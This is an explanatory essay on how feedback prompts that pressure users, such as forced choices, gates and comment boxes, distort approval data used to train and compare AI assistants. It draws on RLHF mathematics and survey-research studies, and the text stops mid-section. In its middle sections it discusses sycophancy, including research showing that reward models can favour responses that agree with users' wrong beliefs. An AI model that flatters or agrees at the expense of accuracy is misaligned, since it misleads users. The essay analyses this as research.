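# Approval collected under pressure and its value as a training signal

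## How users' approval becomes a training signal

Companies that run AI assistants ask users to judge the answers. ChatGPT and Claude have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some products also include a short rating question or let users pick the better of two answers. The companies use this feedback to track how their products are doing, to choose between versions of a model and, in some cases, to train the next one. They also design the conditions under which users give feedback, and some of those conditions make one judgement much easier to give than another.

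In *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, David Young wrote that ChatGPT would interrupt his research or story outlining on his iPad by showing him two answers side by side and asking him to choose. The panes cut off the edges of the text, so he had to scroll back and forth to read both answers. When he was short of time, he skipped the question or picked an answer at random to get back to work. In the data, a random pick looks the same as one made by someone who read both answers and preferred one.

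### What the buttons record

Approval here means any recorded positive judgement of an AI response or session: a thumbs-up, a high rating, or the choice of one response over another.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are the most common way to collect users' approval. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 asked for feedback, typically through a yes-or-no vote. The buttons usually sit under a single response, but users don't always take them to rate only that response. eBay users who tried the researchers' prototype disagreed about whether the buttons rated the text just above them or the whole feature.

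Some ratings cover a whole session, such as answers to the question "How is Claude doing this session?" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. If the session included forty responses, a good rating doesn't show which of them led the user to give it.

The third form is a choice between two responses to the same prompt. It records only that the user preferred one response to the other, and both may be bad. In the forum post *Stupid Feature*, a ChatGPT user complains that he felt forced to choose between two answers that differed in one capital letter, and at other times between two wrong ones. Some interfaces don't force a choice. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous models and can declare a tie. He also calls the design of such interfaces more an art than a science, because researchers have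 hardly studied how small changes in them affect what users do.

### From a press to a changed model

Human judgements shape a model's behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce responses that people favour. Lambert divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements and use them to train a reward model, a second model (usually a language model with a new output layer) that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, the first model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

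Suppose a user has seen responses A and B and pressed A. The standard way to learn from that press is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the two scores, r_A and r_B, into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model currently scores A at 2 and B at 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. This is the predicted probability that a person will choose A over B. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, since only the difference counts.

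Training then adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more probable. Each choice pulls on the difference between the scores with a force equal to one minus the probability the reward model had given that choice, so unexpected choices pull harder. A vote for A, which the model had given a probability of 0.73, pulls with a force of 0.27, and a vote for B pulls with a force of 0.73. Because training uses the recorded choice and not the reason for it, a careless vote for the worse response moves the reward model nearly three times as far as a considered vote for the better one. Over many votes, the pulls balance when the predicted share of votes for each response matches the recorded share.

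Training on wins and losses also discards how strongly raters preferred a response. In some early RLHF work, raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly for one response to strongly for the other. Lambert notes that the developers reduced these ratings to a win or loss before training the reward model, so a weak preference counted the same as a strong one.

A thumb or heart on a single response doesn't compare it with another response, so it needs different treatment. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the method Meta built for its assistant. Users could press and hold a response to give it a heart, and did so for about one message in a thousand. The team labeled messages with a heart 1 and the rest 0. They assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of the conversation, the latest prompt, the response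 and the label, and over-represented the hearts so that they made up a tenth of the set. They then trained a reward model on these examples to predict how likely a response was to receive a heart.

That prediction then guided the training of a larger language model. The larger model wrote four candidate responses to each prompt, and the update moved it towards the one the reward model scored highest, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety scored responses to their own prompts. Han and colleagues weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and tried weights of 0.1 and 0.3 for the hearts.

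At this stage, the reward model applies whatever pattern it learned from past presses of the heart to responses that no user has seen. Training then makes the features of the text that went along with those presses more common, whether people pressed the heart because an answer was good or for some other reason.

### Ratings that never reach training

Many ratings are used to compare models rather than to train them. Lambert says the application determines whether choices collected inside a product are used to train future models or only to compare existing ones. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests a promising new model on a small number of users before launch and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. Ratings used this way don't directly adjust a model, but they help the company decide which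 model to release to everyone. The same data can be used for both training and comparison, as thumbs ratings were in the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

AI companies' published terms are fairly permissive about training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In ChatGPT, either rating allows OpenAI to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists training among the possible uses of a rating, along with research and analysis of the service. In AI Studio, Google records the rating or vote together with the prompt and the responses on offer, and Google's *Feedback* says the purpose is to develop its products and machine-learning technologies. The session question in Claude Code is an exception, since Anthropic's *Data usage* calls it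 a satisfaction metric and rules out training on users' answers. These terms cover what a company may do, but how much weight a rating carries in training is mostly not public.

The effect of a flaw in approval data depends on how the data is used. If many users press thumbs-up on any response they see just to close the feedback box, a satisfaction figure based on those presses will be too high. A reward model trained on them may be barely affected, because the habit raises the ratings of good and bad responses alike and leaves their ranking unchanged.

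### Opinion, answer and silence

From here on, a person's "sincere opinion" means the judgement they would report if answering, declining and disapproving all took no effort and had no consequences. The "recorded answer" is what the company's system stores. On some days, the system stored an answer for Young about two responses he had not read and had no opinion about.

Silence is harder to interpret than either. Someone who doesn't use the thumbs buttons may be content, annoyed, busy or unaware that they exist. Meta's labelling assigned a 0 in all of these cases, just as it did when someone disliked the response. In a side-by-side test, a skipped question normally leaves no pair to learn from, so the views of people who skip are missing. The ChatGPT user who wrote *Give users an option to opt out of response selection* deletes the whole chat whenever the question appears, so their opinion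 of the two responses is lost too.

A sincere opinion can be mistaken. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are judgements made under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, not ground truth, and that a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Time pressure makes the recorded ratings differ from what people think, but a liking for confidence is part of the opinion itself, so redesigning the feedback button will not remove it.

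What users record can differ from what they think, either randomly or systematically. Random error has no consistent direction, so it cancels out over many answers. Systematic error leans one way, so collecting more answers doesn't remove it and makes the skewed result look better established.

The earlier example shows how much this matters. Suppose 73 per cent of people sincerely prefer response A, but two fifths of all those asked (an invented figure) are in too much of a hurry to say what they prefer. If the hurried people press at random, A's recorded share drops to 64 per cent and the score difference that fits the data shrinks from 1 to 0.57, but the reward model still puts A first. Suppose instead that B is warmer and the hurried people all press B because turning it down feels rude. A's share then falls to 44 per cent, the difference becomes −0.25, and the reward model puts B first.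 The number of hurried answers is the same in both cases. Collecting ten times as many votes would make the ranking more certain in both, even though it is wrong in the second.

### Three kinds of pressure

Pressure means any disadvantage a prompt attaches to declining to answer or answering negatively. It comes in three main kinds, and a single prompt can combine them.

Some forms don't let people skip a question, a design known as forced answering. For example, a dentist's online form might keep its "Next" button grey until the patient has scored the waiting room from 1 to 5, so even a patient who never noticed the waiting room has to score it. In AI products, Frik and colleagues found feedback forms with a compulsory comment box, and others with a compulsory multiple-choice question that might not list the user's problem.

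A prompt may also obstruct what people are trying to do. A gate is a prompt that they must answer before they can continue using a product or get something they want. For example, a train's wifi page may require passengers to rate the journey before it connects them. Other prompts allow a refusal but interrupt the task, or return after the person has declined or ignored them, which is nagging. Both kinds take time and attention, and the burden grows with the urgency of the interrupted task. Google states that feedback in AI Studio is always voluntary, so users may decline, but this doesn't establish how easy declining is.

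The last kind is social, meaning the discomfort, guilt or fear of consequences that comes with giving a negative answer. When a waiter asks whether everything was all right, most diners say yes, including some who didn't like the soup, because complaining would be awkward and not answering would be odd.

Hurry and social pressure may affect ratings differently. A hurried person comparing two long answers may pick either one, and if the product shuffles which response appears on which side, even a habit of picking the left one only adds random error. Social pressure pushes ratings towards praise, and its effect on training depends on whether it favours some responses over others. An apologetic or affectionate response may well be harder to mark down than a curt one of equal quality, in which case the reward model would learn to give higher scores to apology and affection.

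The result could look like sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Sycophancy alone does not prove that users were pressured, though, because people can sincerely enjoy flattery, and a freely given thumbs-up would accurately record that enjoyment.

For any such feedback prompt, we need to know how much the recorded answer tells us about the user's sincere opinion, and whether the errors change what a model learns. The error rate alone doesn't determine the effect on training. If half the users press a button at random, each press is weak evidence of what that user thinks, but with enough presses the better response will still rank first. Another prompt may get honest answers from nearly everyone and still mislead training where opinion is closely divided, if the few remaining users all favor the same kind of response.

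## What an answer given under pressure reveals

A user who sees a feedback prompt can approve, disapprove or decline to answer. Each option burdens the user, if only by taking a moment's attention, and the company that designs the prompt determines most of that burden. If a comment box opens only after a thumbs-down, disapproving takes longer than approving. If the prompt has no close button, declining means giving up whatever the prompt is blocking. To infer a user's opinion from a thumbs-up, we need to know how burdensome the alternatives would have been for that user.

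*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) builds a general account of learning from feedback around this point. The paper is about robots, and one of its examples is an off switch. Someone who switches off a moving robot could have let it carry on, so the press is evidence that they preferred having it stand still to what it was about to do. Jeon and colleagues call feedback a reward-rational choice if the person picks from a set of options, each option corresponds to something the robot might do, and the person is more likely to pick options with better results. Often nobody has written the options down, so a learner has to guess them, and a wrong guess can lead to wrong conclusions about what the person wants.

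The account comes with a formula:

P(option) = exp(k × value of that option) / sum of exp(k × value) over all the options

The number k measures how closely the person's choices follow the values. When k is large, they nearly always take the best option, and when k is zero, they pick at random. Jeon and colleagues show that the formula also describes satisficing, or settling for a good enough answer. The more a person is willing to lose by not looking for the best option, the lower their k.

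The formula applies to a feedback prompt if we subtract the burden of choosing each option from that option's value. Suppose that, before this subtraction, a dissatisfied user values disapproving at 2, declining to answer at 1 and approving at 0, and that k is 1. These invented values illustrate how much the prompt's design can matter.

| Design of the prompt | Approves | Declines | Disapproves |
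|---|---|---|---|
| All three options are free | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| Disapproving costs 2 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Disapproving costs 2 and the user can't decline | 50% | – | 50% |

The user has the same low opinion of the response in every row. Making disapproval more difficult mostly leads them not to answer. If they then lose the option not to answer, they give answers instead, half of which are approvals. Hurry changes k instead. A user in a hurry pays less attention to the values and so comes closer to pressing each available button equally often.

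Someone who analyses the presses without knowing how the choice was set up will misread them, though how badly depends on what they want to find out. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examined learners that assume a different set of options from the one the person had. The resulting losses range from none to drastic, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). A forced choice between two wrong answers can produce either extreme. A reward model trained on the press correctly learns which answer is less wrong, but an analyst who treats the press as a sign of satisfaction overcounts satisfied users.

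Feedback also depends on what the user expected. Jeon and colleagues draw on studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how it did relative to their expectations, so they interpret a punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person had expected. On that interpretation, a thumbs-down means that the answer was worse than the user is used to, and the share of thumbs-down could stay level for years while the answers improved, if users' expectations rose too.

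Users also choose how to react. Someone who dislikes an answer can press thumbs-down, rephrase the question or close the window, and Jeon and colleagues point out that this choice is itself informative. The ChatGPT user who deletes the whole chat when a comparison appears could have picked either answer and moved on. Deleting the chat is therefore decent evidence of how much they mind being asked to compare, but very little evidence about the two answers.

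Collecting more approvals of the same kind doesn't reveal which pressures produced them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone never settles what a person wants, because any behaviour fits any preferences under a suitable account of how the person turns preferences into actions. Choosing the simplest account doesn't help, because "she wants X and pursues it sensibly" is about as simple as "she wants the opposite of X and reliably does the worst thing for getting it". To infer what she wants, we need some assumption about how people act that comes from outside the data.

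Feedback logs have a milder form of the problem, because different levels of satisfaction can produce the same approval rate. A log would show 76 per cent approval if 76 per cent of users were satisfied and everyone answered honestly. It would show the same rate if 60 per cent were satisfied and two fifths of the others approved to get rid of the prompt, or if only half were satisfied and slightly more than half of the others approved for that reason.

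### How much an approval is worth

Two rates describe what a prompt does to a yes-or-no rating:

α = P(approval recorded | satisfied)

β = P(approval recorded | dissatisfied)

"Satisfied" means that the user's sincere opinion is positive. If everyone answers honestly and nobody slips, α is 1 and β is 0. An approval multiplies the odds that the user was satisfied by α/β, and a disapproval multiplies them by (1−α)/(1−β). A ratio near 1 means that the answer hardly changes what we should believe. If α equals β, both ratios are exactly 1 and the answers carry no information at all. (The second ratio assumes that everyone gives one of the two answers. Where people can decline, disapproval and silence each need a ratio of their own.)

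Suppose 1,000 users rate a session and 600 of them are satisfied. The odds that any one user is satisfied then start at 600 to 400, or 1.5.

Suppose users face a penalty for disapproving, and 40 per cent of the dissatisfied users approve to avoid it. All the satisfied users approve too, so α is 1 and β is 0.4. The company records 760 approvals, of which 600 (79 per cent) are sincere. The ratio α/β is 2.5, so an approval raises the odds that the user who gave it is satisfied from 1.5 to 3.75. The 240 disapprovals are all sincere, because satisfied users had no reason to disapprove.

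In another case, that burden is gone, and 40 per cent of all users, satisfied or not, press a button at random to get back to work. Half of the random presses land on each button, which makes α 0.8 and β 0.2. The company records 560 approvals, of which 480 (86 per cent) match the user's opinion, and 440 disapprovals, of which 320 (73 per cent) match. Some of these matches are luck, including 120 of the 480 matching approvals, which came from satisfied users who pressed at random.

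Pressure towards approval makes approvals less reliable but not disapprovals, so a company that knows its prompt discourages criticism can still trust the criticism it gets. When people answer at random, both answers become less reliable, and more than a quarter of the complaints come from people who had nothing to complain about.

In the example, random pressing produced more wrong answers than pressure towards approval, 200 against 160, but its overall approval rate was closer to the true 60 per cent. Random pressing gave 56 per cent, because errors in one direction partly offset errors in the other, while pressure towards approval gave 76 per cent. Random pressing got so close only because 60 is near 50. If 900 of the 1,000 users had been satisfied, the same random pressing would have produced an approval rate of 74 per cent, well below the true 90.

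If the 160 reluctant users in the first case could easily close the prompt, they would do so without answering, and all 600 approvals would be sincere. The approval rate among those who answered would still be too high, at 71 per cent, because everyone who closed the prompt was dissatisfied.

The general rule, with s for the share of users who are satisfied, is:

recorded approval rate = α × s + β × (1 − s)

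Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derived this equation for any yes-or-no label and let both rates vary between items. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, apply it to feedback on single AI responses, such as likes and clicks. Anyone who knew α and β could solve it for s and correct the average. But Pan and colleagues note that the rates generally can't be recovered from the noisy feedback alone, so they assume access to a small set of clean judgements as well. They also expect the rates to vary between responses. People tend to agree when one response breaks a clear instruction. But if one response offers practical help and another offers sympathy, both may be reasonable, and the recorded feedback is more likely to differ from whatever counts as the true preference.

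### What random pressing costs in training

Training a reward model doesn't require an accurate approval rate. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that training improves the model if the reward puts every pair of responses in the right order, even if the scores are wrong. The proof assumes the ideal case, where training finds the best model for that reward. The value of approval collected under pressure therefore depends on whether the pressure changes the order, and on how many labels it takes to find the order.

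If 55 per cent of users sincerely prefer response A to another of nearly equal quality, and a share λ of users press at random, the recorded share for A is 50 + (1 − λ) × 5 per cent. With λ at 0.4, A still leads with 53 per cent, but its margin over an even split shrinks from 5 points to 3 and is harder to tell from chance. About 400 honest votes are enough to put A's share two standard errors above 50 per cent. When two fifths of the votes are random, it takes about 1,100.

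Chance variation falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so if the signal shrinks by some factor, the number of labels needed grows by the square of that factor. If a share λ of people press at random, each label carries (1 − λ)² times as much information as it otherwise would. For λ = 0.4 that is 0.36, so a company needs about 2.8 times as many labels to learn as much.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove the same rate for a corrected version of DPO, a method that trains directly on people's choices without a separate reward model. Their upper bound on the trained model's error is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε) and to 1/√n, where ε is the share of flipped labels and n is the number of labels. Someone pressing at random contradicts their own preference half the time, so ε is λ/2 and the first factor becomes 1/(1 − λ). Keeping the same bound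 therefore requires 1/(1 − λ)² times as many labels.

Random presses remove more information from each label when opinion is lopsided. If 90 per cent of users prefer A and we want to know how much better A is, the same 40 per cent of random presses leaves each label with about a sixth of its information.

Nishimori and colleagues also confirm that if the product shuffles which side each answer appears on, a habit of picking the left-hand answer has the same effect on reward modelling as pressing at random.

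Experiments broadly agree that training can tolerate mild random error in the labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's score on RewardBench, where guessing gets about 0.5, was 0.80 with a quarter of the labels replaced by random ones, 0.76 with half and 0.72 with three quarters. It fell to 0.53 only when every label was random. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed about a third of 300,000 labels, and performance still followed the same trend as the number of comparisons grew, though a little less neatly. The paper suggests that more comparisons would be needed for the noise to average out. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that the harm grows faster as errors increase. Another 10 points of error lowered performance by less than 10 points when under 30 per cent of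 labels were wrong, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when over 40 per cent were.

The damage can still be hard to notice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the winner and loser in a growing share of comparisons and trained reward models on the result. For a small model, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when 16 per cent of labels were wrong. For a larger model, it halved at 33 per cent. Since random pressing gives a wrong label half the time, those figures correspond to about a third and two thirds of users pressing at random. Yet with 10 per cent of labels swapped, the small model's accuracy in picking the preferred response fell by only 0.9 points, so an ordinary accuracy check would probably have missed the problem.

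Wu also found that a reward model trained on random labels still develops a bias toward longer responses. The correlation between score and length rose as the labels got worse, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half the labels were wrong. Using those scores to pick the best of 64 candidate answers would have produced higher scores, but the answers would have been no better than a random pick, as judged by the model trained on clean labels.

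Small samples are even more easily distorted. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took 55,000 votes from the public comparison site now called Arena and replaced 10 per cent with random ones. By the formula above, that removes only 19 per cent of the information per vote, but of the three models they followed, one rose five places on the leaderboard, another fell five, and the third did not move. Less than a tenth of the votes involved these three models, so there was little data to average the errors out. Zhao and colleagues add that individual random votes are hard to spot because honest people disagree so much. Four students with clear instructions and unlimited time agreed very little when they rated answers to open-ended questions.

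Counting labels can also overstate the information they contain if something sways many people at once. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), which is about paid raters working under strain, gives an example in which 1,000 raters are split into groups of 200 and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1. Together, these raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Judgements from users who all meet the same irritating prompt on the same day might be correlated in a similar way, though nobody seems to have measured this.

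### Pressure that favours one response

If a user is equally generous to both answers in a comparison, the difference between them doesn't change, so the bias cancels out. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) similarly point out that training a reward model on comparisons determines a response's score only relative to other responses to the same prompt.

Suppose users rate single responses with a thumbs up or down, and version A of an assistant satisfies 70 per cent of its users while version B satisfies 60 per cent. All the satisfied users approve, and so do 40 per cent of the dissatisfied ones. A then gets 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 82 per cent approval, and B gets 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 76 per cent. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, but A still scores higher. By the equation of Menon and colleagues, constant error rates multiply every gap by α − β, where α is the share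 of satisfied users who approve and β is the share of dissatisfied users who approve. The order therefore stays the same as long as α is greater than β.

Now suppose B is warmer than A. It thanks people, apologises and says it hopes it has helped, which makes it harder for dissatisfied users to mark it down. If B's β rises to 0.7 while A's stays at 0.4, B gets 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 88 per cent and beats A's 82, even though nobody's opinion of either version has changed. Any β above 0.55 would have put B ahead.

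This is response-dependent bias, an error in approval whose size varies with what the AI said. Menon and colleagues show that error rates that vary from item to item can put items in the wrong order, but don't always. Under some further conditions, the order is preserved, for example, when errors depend only on a response's quality and are most common where opinion is evenly divided. A warm manner doesn't meet this condition, because it raises β without satisfying anyone.

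When we average approval over many users, those who feel the least pressure to approve have the most influence, so even a bias that depends only on the user can change the result. Suppose half the users are polite, with an 80 per cent chance of approving when dissatisfied, and the other half are blunt and always honest. Version A satisfies 90 per cent of the polite users and 50 per cent of the blunt ones, while version B satisfies 50 and 70 per cent. A satisfies more people overall, 70 per cent against 60. But the polite users record 98 per cent approval for A and 90 for B, and the blunt users record 50 and 70, so A averages 74 and B averages 80. Each user was equally lenient towards both versions, but politeness reduced a 40-point preference for A to 8 points, while the blunt users' 20-point preference for B counted in full.

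Biases that come from the prompt also need care. People may be more willing to approve any answer in a chat about a birthday party than in one about a tax bill. This doesn't matter when they compare two answers to the same request, but thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single responses come from different requests. If cheerful requests tend to get cheerful answers, a reward model may learn to score cheerful answers higher. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) assumes a constant error rate across queries and, without further assumptions, offers no guarantee when the rate can vary freely between them.

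The effect of a tilt in the labels depends on later training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider two responses that raters would choose equally often, until the raters' circumstances push the share for one of them to 53 per cent. A reward model that fits those votes exactly scores the favoured response 0.12 higher. The final stage of training then multiplies the odds of producing that response rather than the other by exp(0.12/p), where p is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If p is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the odds more than triple. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and haven't measured such a shift in real preference data.

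The later steps have better evidence. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer, produced 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored them all with public reward models. On 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of many candidates made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The experiment involved no pressured users, so it supports the step from scores that favour agreement to changed behaviour, but leaves open whether pressure makes scores favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, as is normal for an assistant's users.

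Bias from pressure probably does the most harm when two responses are close in quality. Wu found that reversing 30 per cent of labels left the reward signal largely intact when the reversed pairs had the clearest winners, but nearly destroyed it when they were the closest pairs. Users are also likely to have the weakest views about close pairs. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between AI responses and then explained their choices. On some trials, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked, and they failed to notice 91 per cent of these swaps. If people hold opinions about close pairs that loosely, slight awkwardness may be enough to change which button they press.

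### Three questions to ask of any pressure

The examples suggest asking how much information a pressure on users destroys, which way it moves their answers, and whether its effect depends on the response.

The side-by-side test that interrupted David Young shows why it helps to distinguish random answers from biased ones. Young picked at random, which only destroyed information, so OpenAI could make up for it by collecting more votes. But if other users picked whichever answer was easier to read in the cut-off panes, the test would have favoured a particular kind of response.

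Teams that report a satisfaction figure should worry most about whether pressure raises or lowers approval, but for ranking or training models, the main concern is whether that effect varies with the response being rated.

That dependence can be hard to notice when a requirement looks the same for everyone, as with the comment box that opens after every thumbs-down. A user can report in three words that the assistant refused to answer, but needs a paragraph to explain that the fourth step of a calculation used the wrong exchange rate, and may not bother when in a hurry. The box would then suppress complaints about subtle errors more than complaints about refusals, and a reward model trained on the ratings would learn to penalize refusals more heavily.

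A company can't tell from logs alone whether this is happening, because a response that gets more approvals may simply be better. It could test this by varying the pressure to approve. Among users of each version, A and B, it would randomly assign some to a prompt that makes disapproving difficult and others to one that adds hardly any difficulty. If A leads under both prompts and its lead is wider under the lighter one, the pressure probably affected both versions about equally. If B leads under the heavier prompt but A leads under the lighter one, the original ranking reflected the prompt as well as the answers.

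## Questions that cannot be skipped

People leave survey questions blank, just as they ignore thumbs buttons. Most online survey software has a setting that makes every question compulsory and shows an error page to anyone who tries to move on without answering. This prevents gaps in the data and keeps people from missing a question by accident.

People often have a reason for leaving a question blank. They may not understand it, none of the answers may fit, or they may think it's too personal. If they can't skip it, they can abandon the survey or give a false or random answer. Researchers can count the people who leave, but false and random answers look like any others.

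### Do people quit or lie?

In *Implementation of the forced answering option within online surveys* (2015), Décieux, Mergener and colleagues tested both possibilities on 625 students from two German universities. The students were unpaid and answered about 100 questions on relationships and sex. Early in the survey, the software randomly gave each student one of three versions. One let them skip any question, one forced them to answer every question, and one forced an answer but offered "prefer not to answer" as an option. Students only found out that they couldn't skip a question when they tried to.

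| | Free to skip | Forced | Forced, with "prefer not to answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 219 | 205 | 201 |
| Quit the survey | 13.7% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Failed an attention check | 12.5% | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| Admitted to dishonest answers | 20.7% | 24.3% | 13.0% |
| Average number of questions left unanswered | 1.3 | 0 | 1.7 |

Requiring answers gained the researchers little, since students who could skip questions left only about one in a hundred blank. It also did little visible harm. There were no statistically significant differences in quitting or in the attention checks, where students had to click a specified answer to show they were reading. Most students found the survey interesting, though, and a less interesting one might have produced more careless clicking.

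The paper nevertheless concludes that forced answering makes people quit. This conclusion rests on a second analysis, which looked separately at the 80 students in the forced version who had tried to skip a question and seen the error page. Of these, 35 per cent quit, compared with 9 per cent of a group combining everyone in the free version with the 125 students in the forced version who never tried to skip. But people who want to skip questions may already be less committed to the survey. The percentages imply that only one of those 125 students quit.

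A fairer comparison would be with the 79 or so students in the free version who skipped a question, but Décieux and colleagues don't report how many of them quit. If all 30 students who quit the free version had skipped a question, that group's quit rate would be 38 per cent, slightly higher than the rate among the students who saw the error page.

Admitted dishonesty was only 3.6 points higher in the forced version than in the free one, which could easily be chance, but it was clearly lower among students who could choose "prefer not to answer". An explicit way to decline seems to have helped more than simply letting students skip the question. These figures depend on students reporting their dishonesty truthfully, and they exclude those who quit before reaching the question.

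The same team ran a larger experiment to find out why forcing people to answer might do harm. In *The Impact of Forced Answering and Reactance on Answering Behavior*, Sischka, Décieux and colleagues (2020) proposed that the cause was reactance, the resistance people feel when someone takes away a freedom. They found that forced answering increased reactance and quitting, and shortened answers to open-ended questions.

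The conference slides *Getting to the Bottom of Response Behavior When Using Forced Answering* report what appears to be the same experiment, with 914 participants. At any point in the survey, people in the forced version were about 1.5 times as likely to quit as people who could skip, though the data were compatible with anything from almost no difference to twice the rate. In the forced version, answers to an open-ended question averaged 54 characters instead of 74, and the share of meaningless answers was 3.6 per cent instead of 0.8. The same proportion of people in both versions admitted to answering dishonestly.

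Reactance explained only a little of this. The team measured it with statements such as "The questionnaire made me angry", and forced answering raised the score only slightly. In the statistical model, reactance accounted for a 13 per cent increase in the odds of quitting and a 4 per cent increase in the odds of faking. The team measured reactance after people had quit, so some quitters may have reported more anger because they had just given up on the survey.

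### Why some studies found no effect

*Forced-response in online surveys* (Stieger, Reips and Voracek, 2007), a study of students at the University of Vienna, reports the largest effect. According to Décieux and colleagues, 64.1 per cent of the students who could not skip questions quit, compared with 18.6 per cent of the others. The study was a quasi-experiment without full random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways too. Forcing answers also seems to have changed who remained, since men and women quit at different rates only when they could skip questions.

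By contrast, Albaum, Roster and colleagues (2010), in *Designing web surveys in marketing research*, found no evidence that forced answering made people in the general US population less likely to finish. Their topics were fairly harmless, which might explain why their results differed from those of the German surveys about sex. But Décieux and colleagues describe a later study by the same group that compared sensitive and less sensitive topics in the United States and Hong Kong and again found no effect on quitting.

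Décieux and colleagues suggest that payment matters more. The studies by Albaum's group used panels whose members earn points or other rewards for completing surveys, so they lose the reward if they quit. Panel members also rarely skip questions even when they can. In a 2024 YouGov experiment with 2,556 people, 99 per cent answered all seven items. Some had to drag and drop their answers, which took an average of 125 seconds instead of 89, but this did not significantly affect how many items they completed, how consistent their answers were or whether they passed an attention check.

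Payment can't be the whole explanation, because the unpaid German students in the 2015 experiment also didn't quit significantly more often when they were forced to answer. That result may be due to chance. If forcing raises the share who quit by about five percentage points, as the later experiment suggests, a study with about 200 people in each group would often find no significant difference.

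Chatbot users are unpaid, but like panel members, they want something that comes after the question. A user who needs help with a tax return by midnight probably won't abandon the conversation because of a compulsory rating. A low quitting rate would then reflect how much users wanted the help, and the company couldn't use it to judge whether their ratings were sincere.

### Opinions produced on demand

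People who stay may still put little thought into their answers. In 1991, the political psychologist Jon Krosnick applied satisficing, or settling for a good enough answer, to surveys. Respondents settle this way more when the question is difficult, when they are less able to answer it and when they have little motivation. All three conditions can apply to a user who has to compare two long answers about an unfamiliar subject in the middle of a task.

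People will answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. In the best-known demonstration, George Bishop, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, asked people whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law that never existed, should be repealed. About a third gave a firm opinion, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a University of Cincinnati notice about a magazine article that recalled the survey. Bishop called such answers "pseudo-opinions". When the question included a "no opinion" option, the share giving an opinion fell to 10 per cent at most, according to Intropsych, an online psychology textbook.

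British respondents have done the same. Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* reports a YouGov poll in which 9 per cent wanted to repeal the invented law and 9 per cent wanted to keep it. Sturgis and Smith (2010) found in *Fictitious issues revisited* that a significant minority of the British public would evaluate policies that didn't exist.

Responses to the YouGov poll split evenly, as we would expect if people were guessing. Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion* reports that Bishop's respondents also divided about evenly. But when the *Washington Post* told people in 1995 that President Clinton wanted to repeal the law, Democrats tended to agree and Republicans to disagree. Respondents still knew nothing about the law, but now they had a cue to base an answer on.

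This matters for feedback on AI because users sometimes have to judge answers they can't evaluate. Suppose someone asks about a rare tax rule and sees two plausible explanations. If they guess at random, their choice only adds noise. If they take the longer explanation as a sign of expertise, and other users do too, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. The experiments with invented laws didn't test this, but they suggest that even a small cue can push responses in one direction when they would otherwise cancel out.

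### Does a "no opinion" button help?

Krosnick and colleagues argued in 2002 against giving people a "don't know" option. In their analysis of face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990, the option reduced the number of usable answers without improving the quality of the rest, and people who could have worked out an opinion chose it to avoid the effort. Many survey organisations still leave it out for this reason.

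Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested this argument in an online experiment with 4,810 people in the United States. Everyone got the same eight policy questions and knew in advance that they could skip any, but only half saw a "don't know" option.

 

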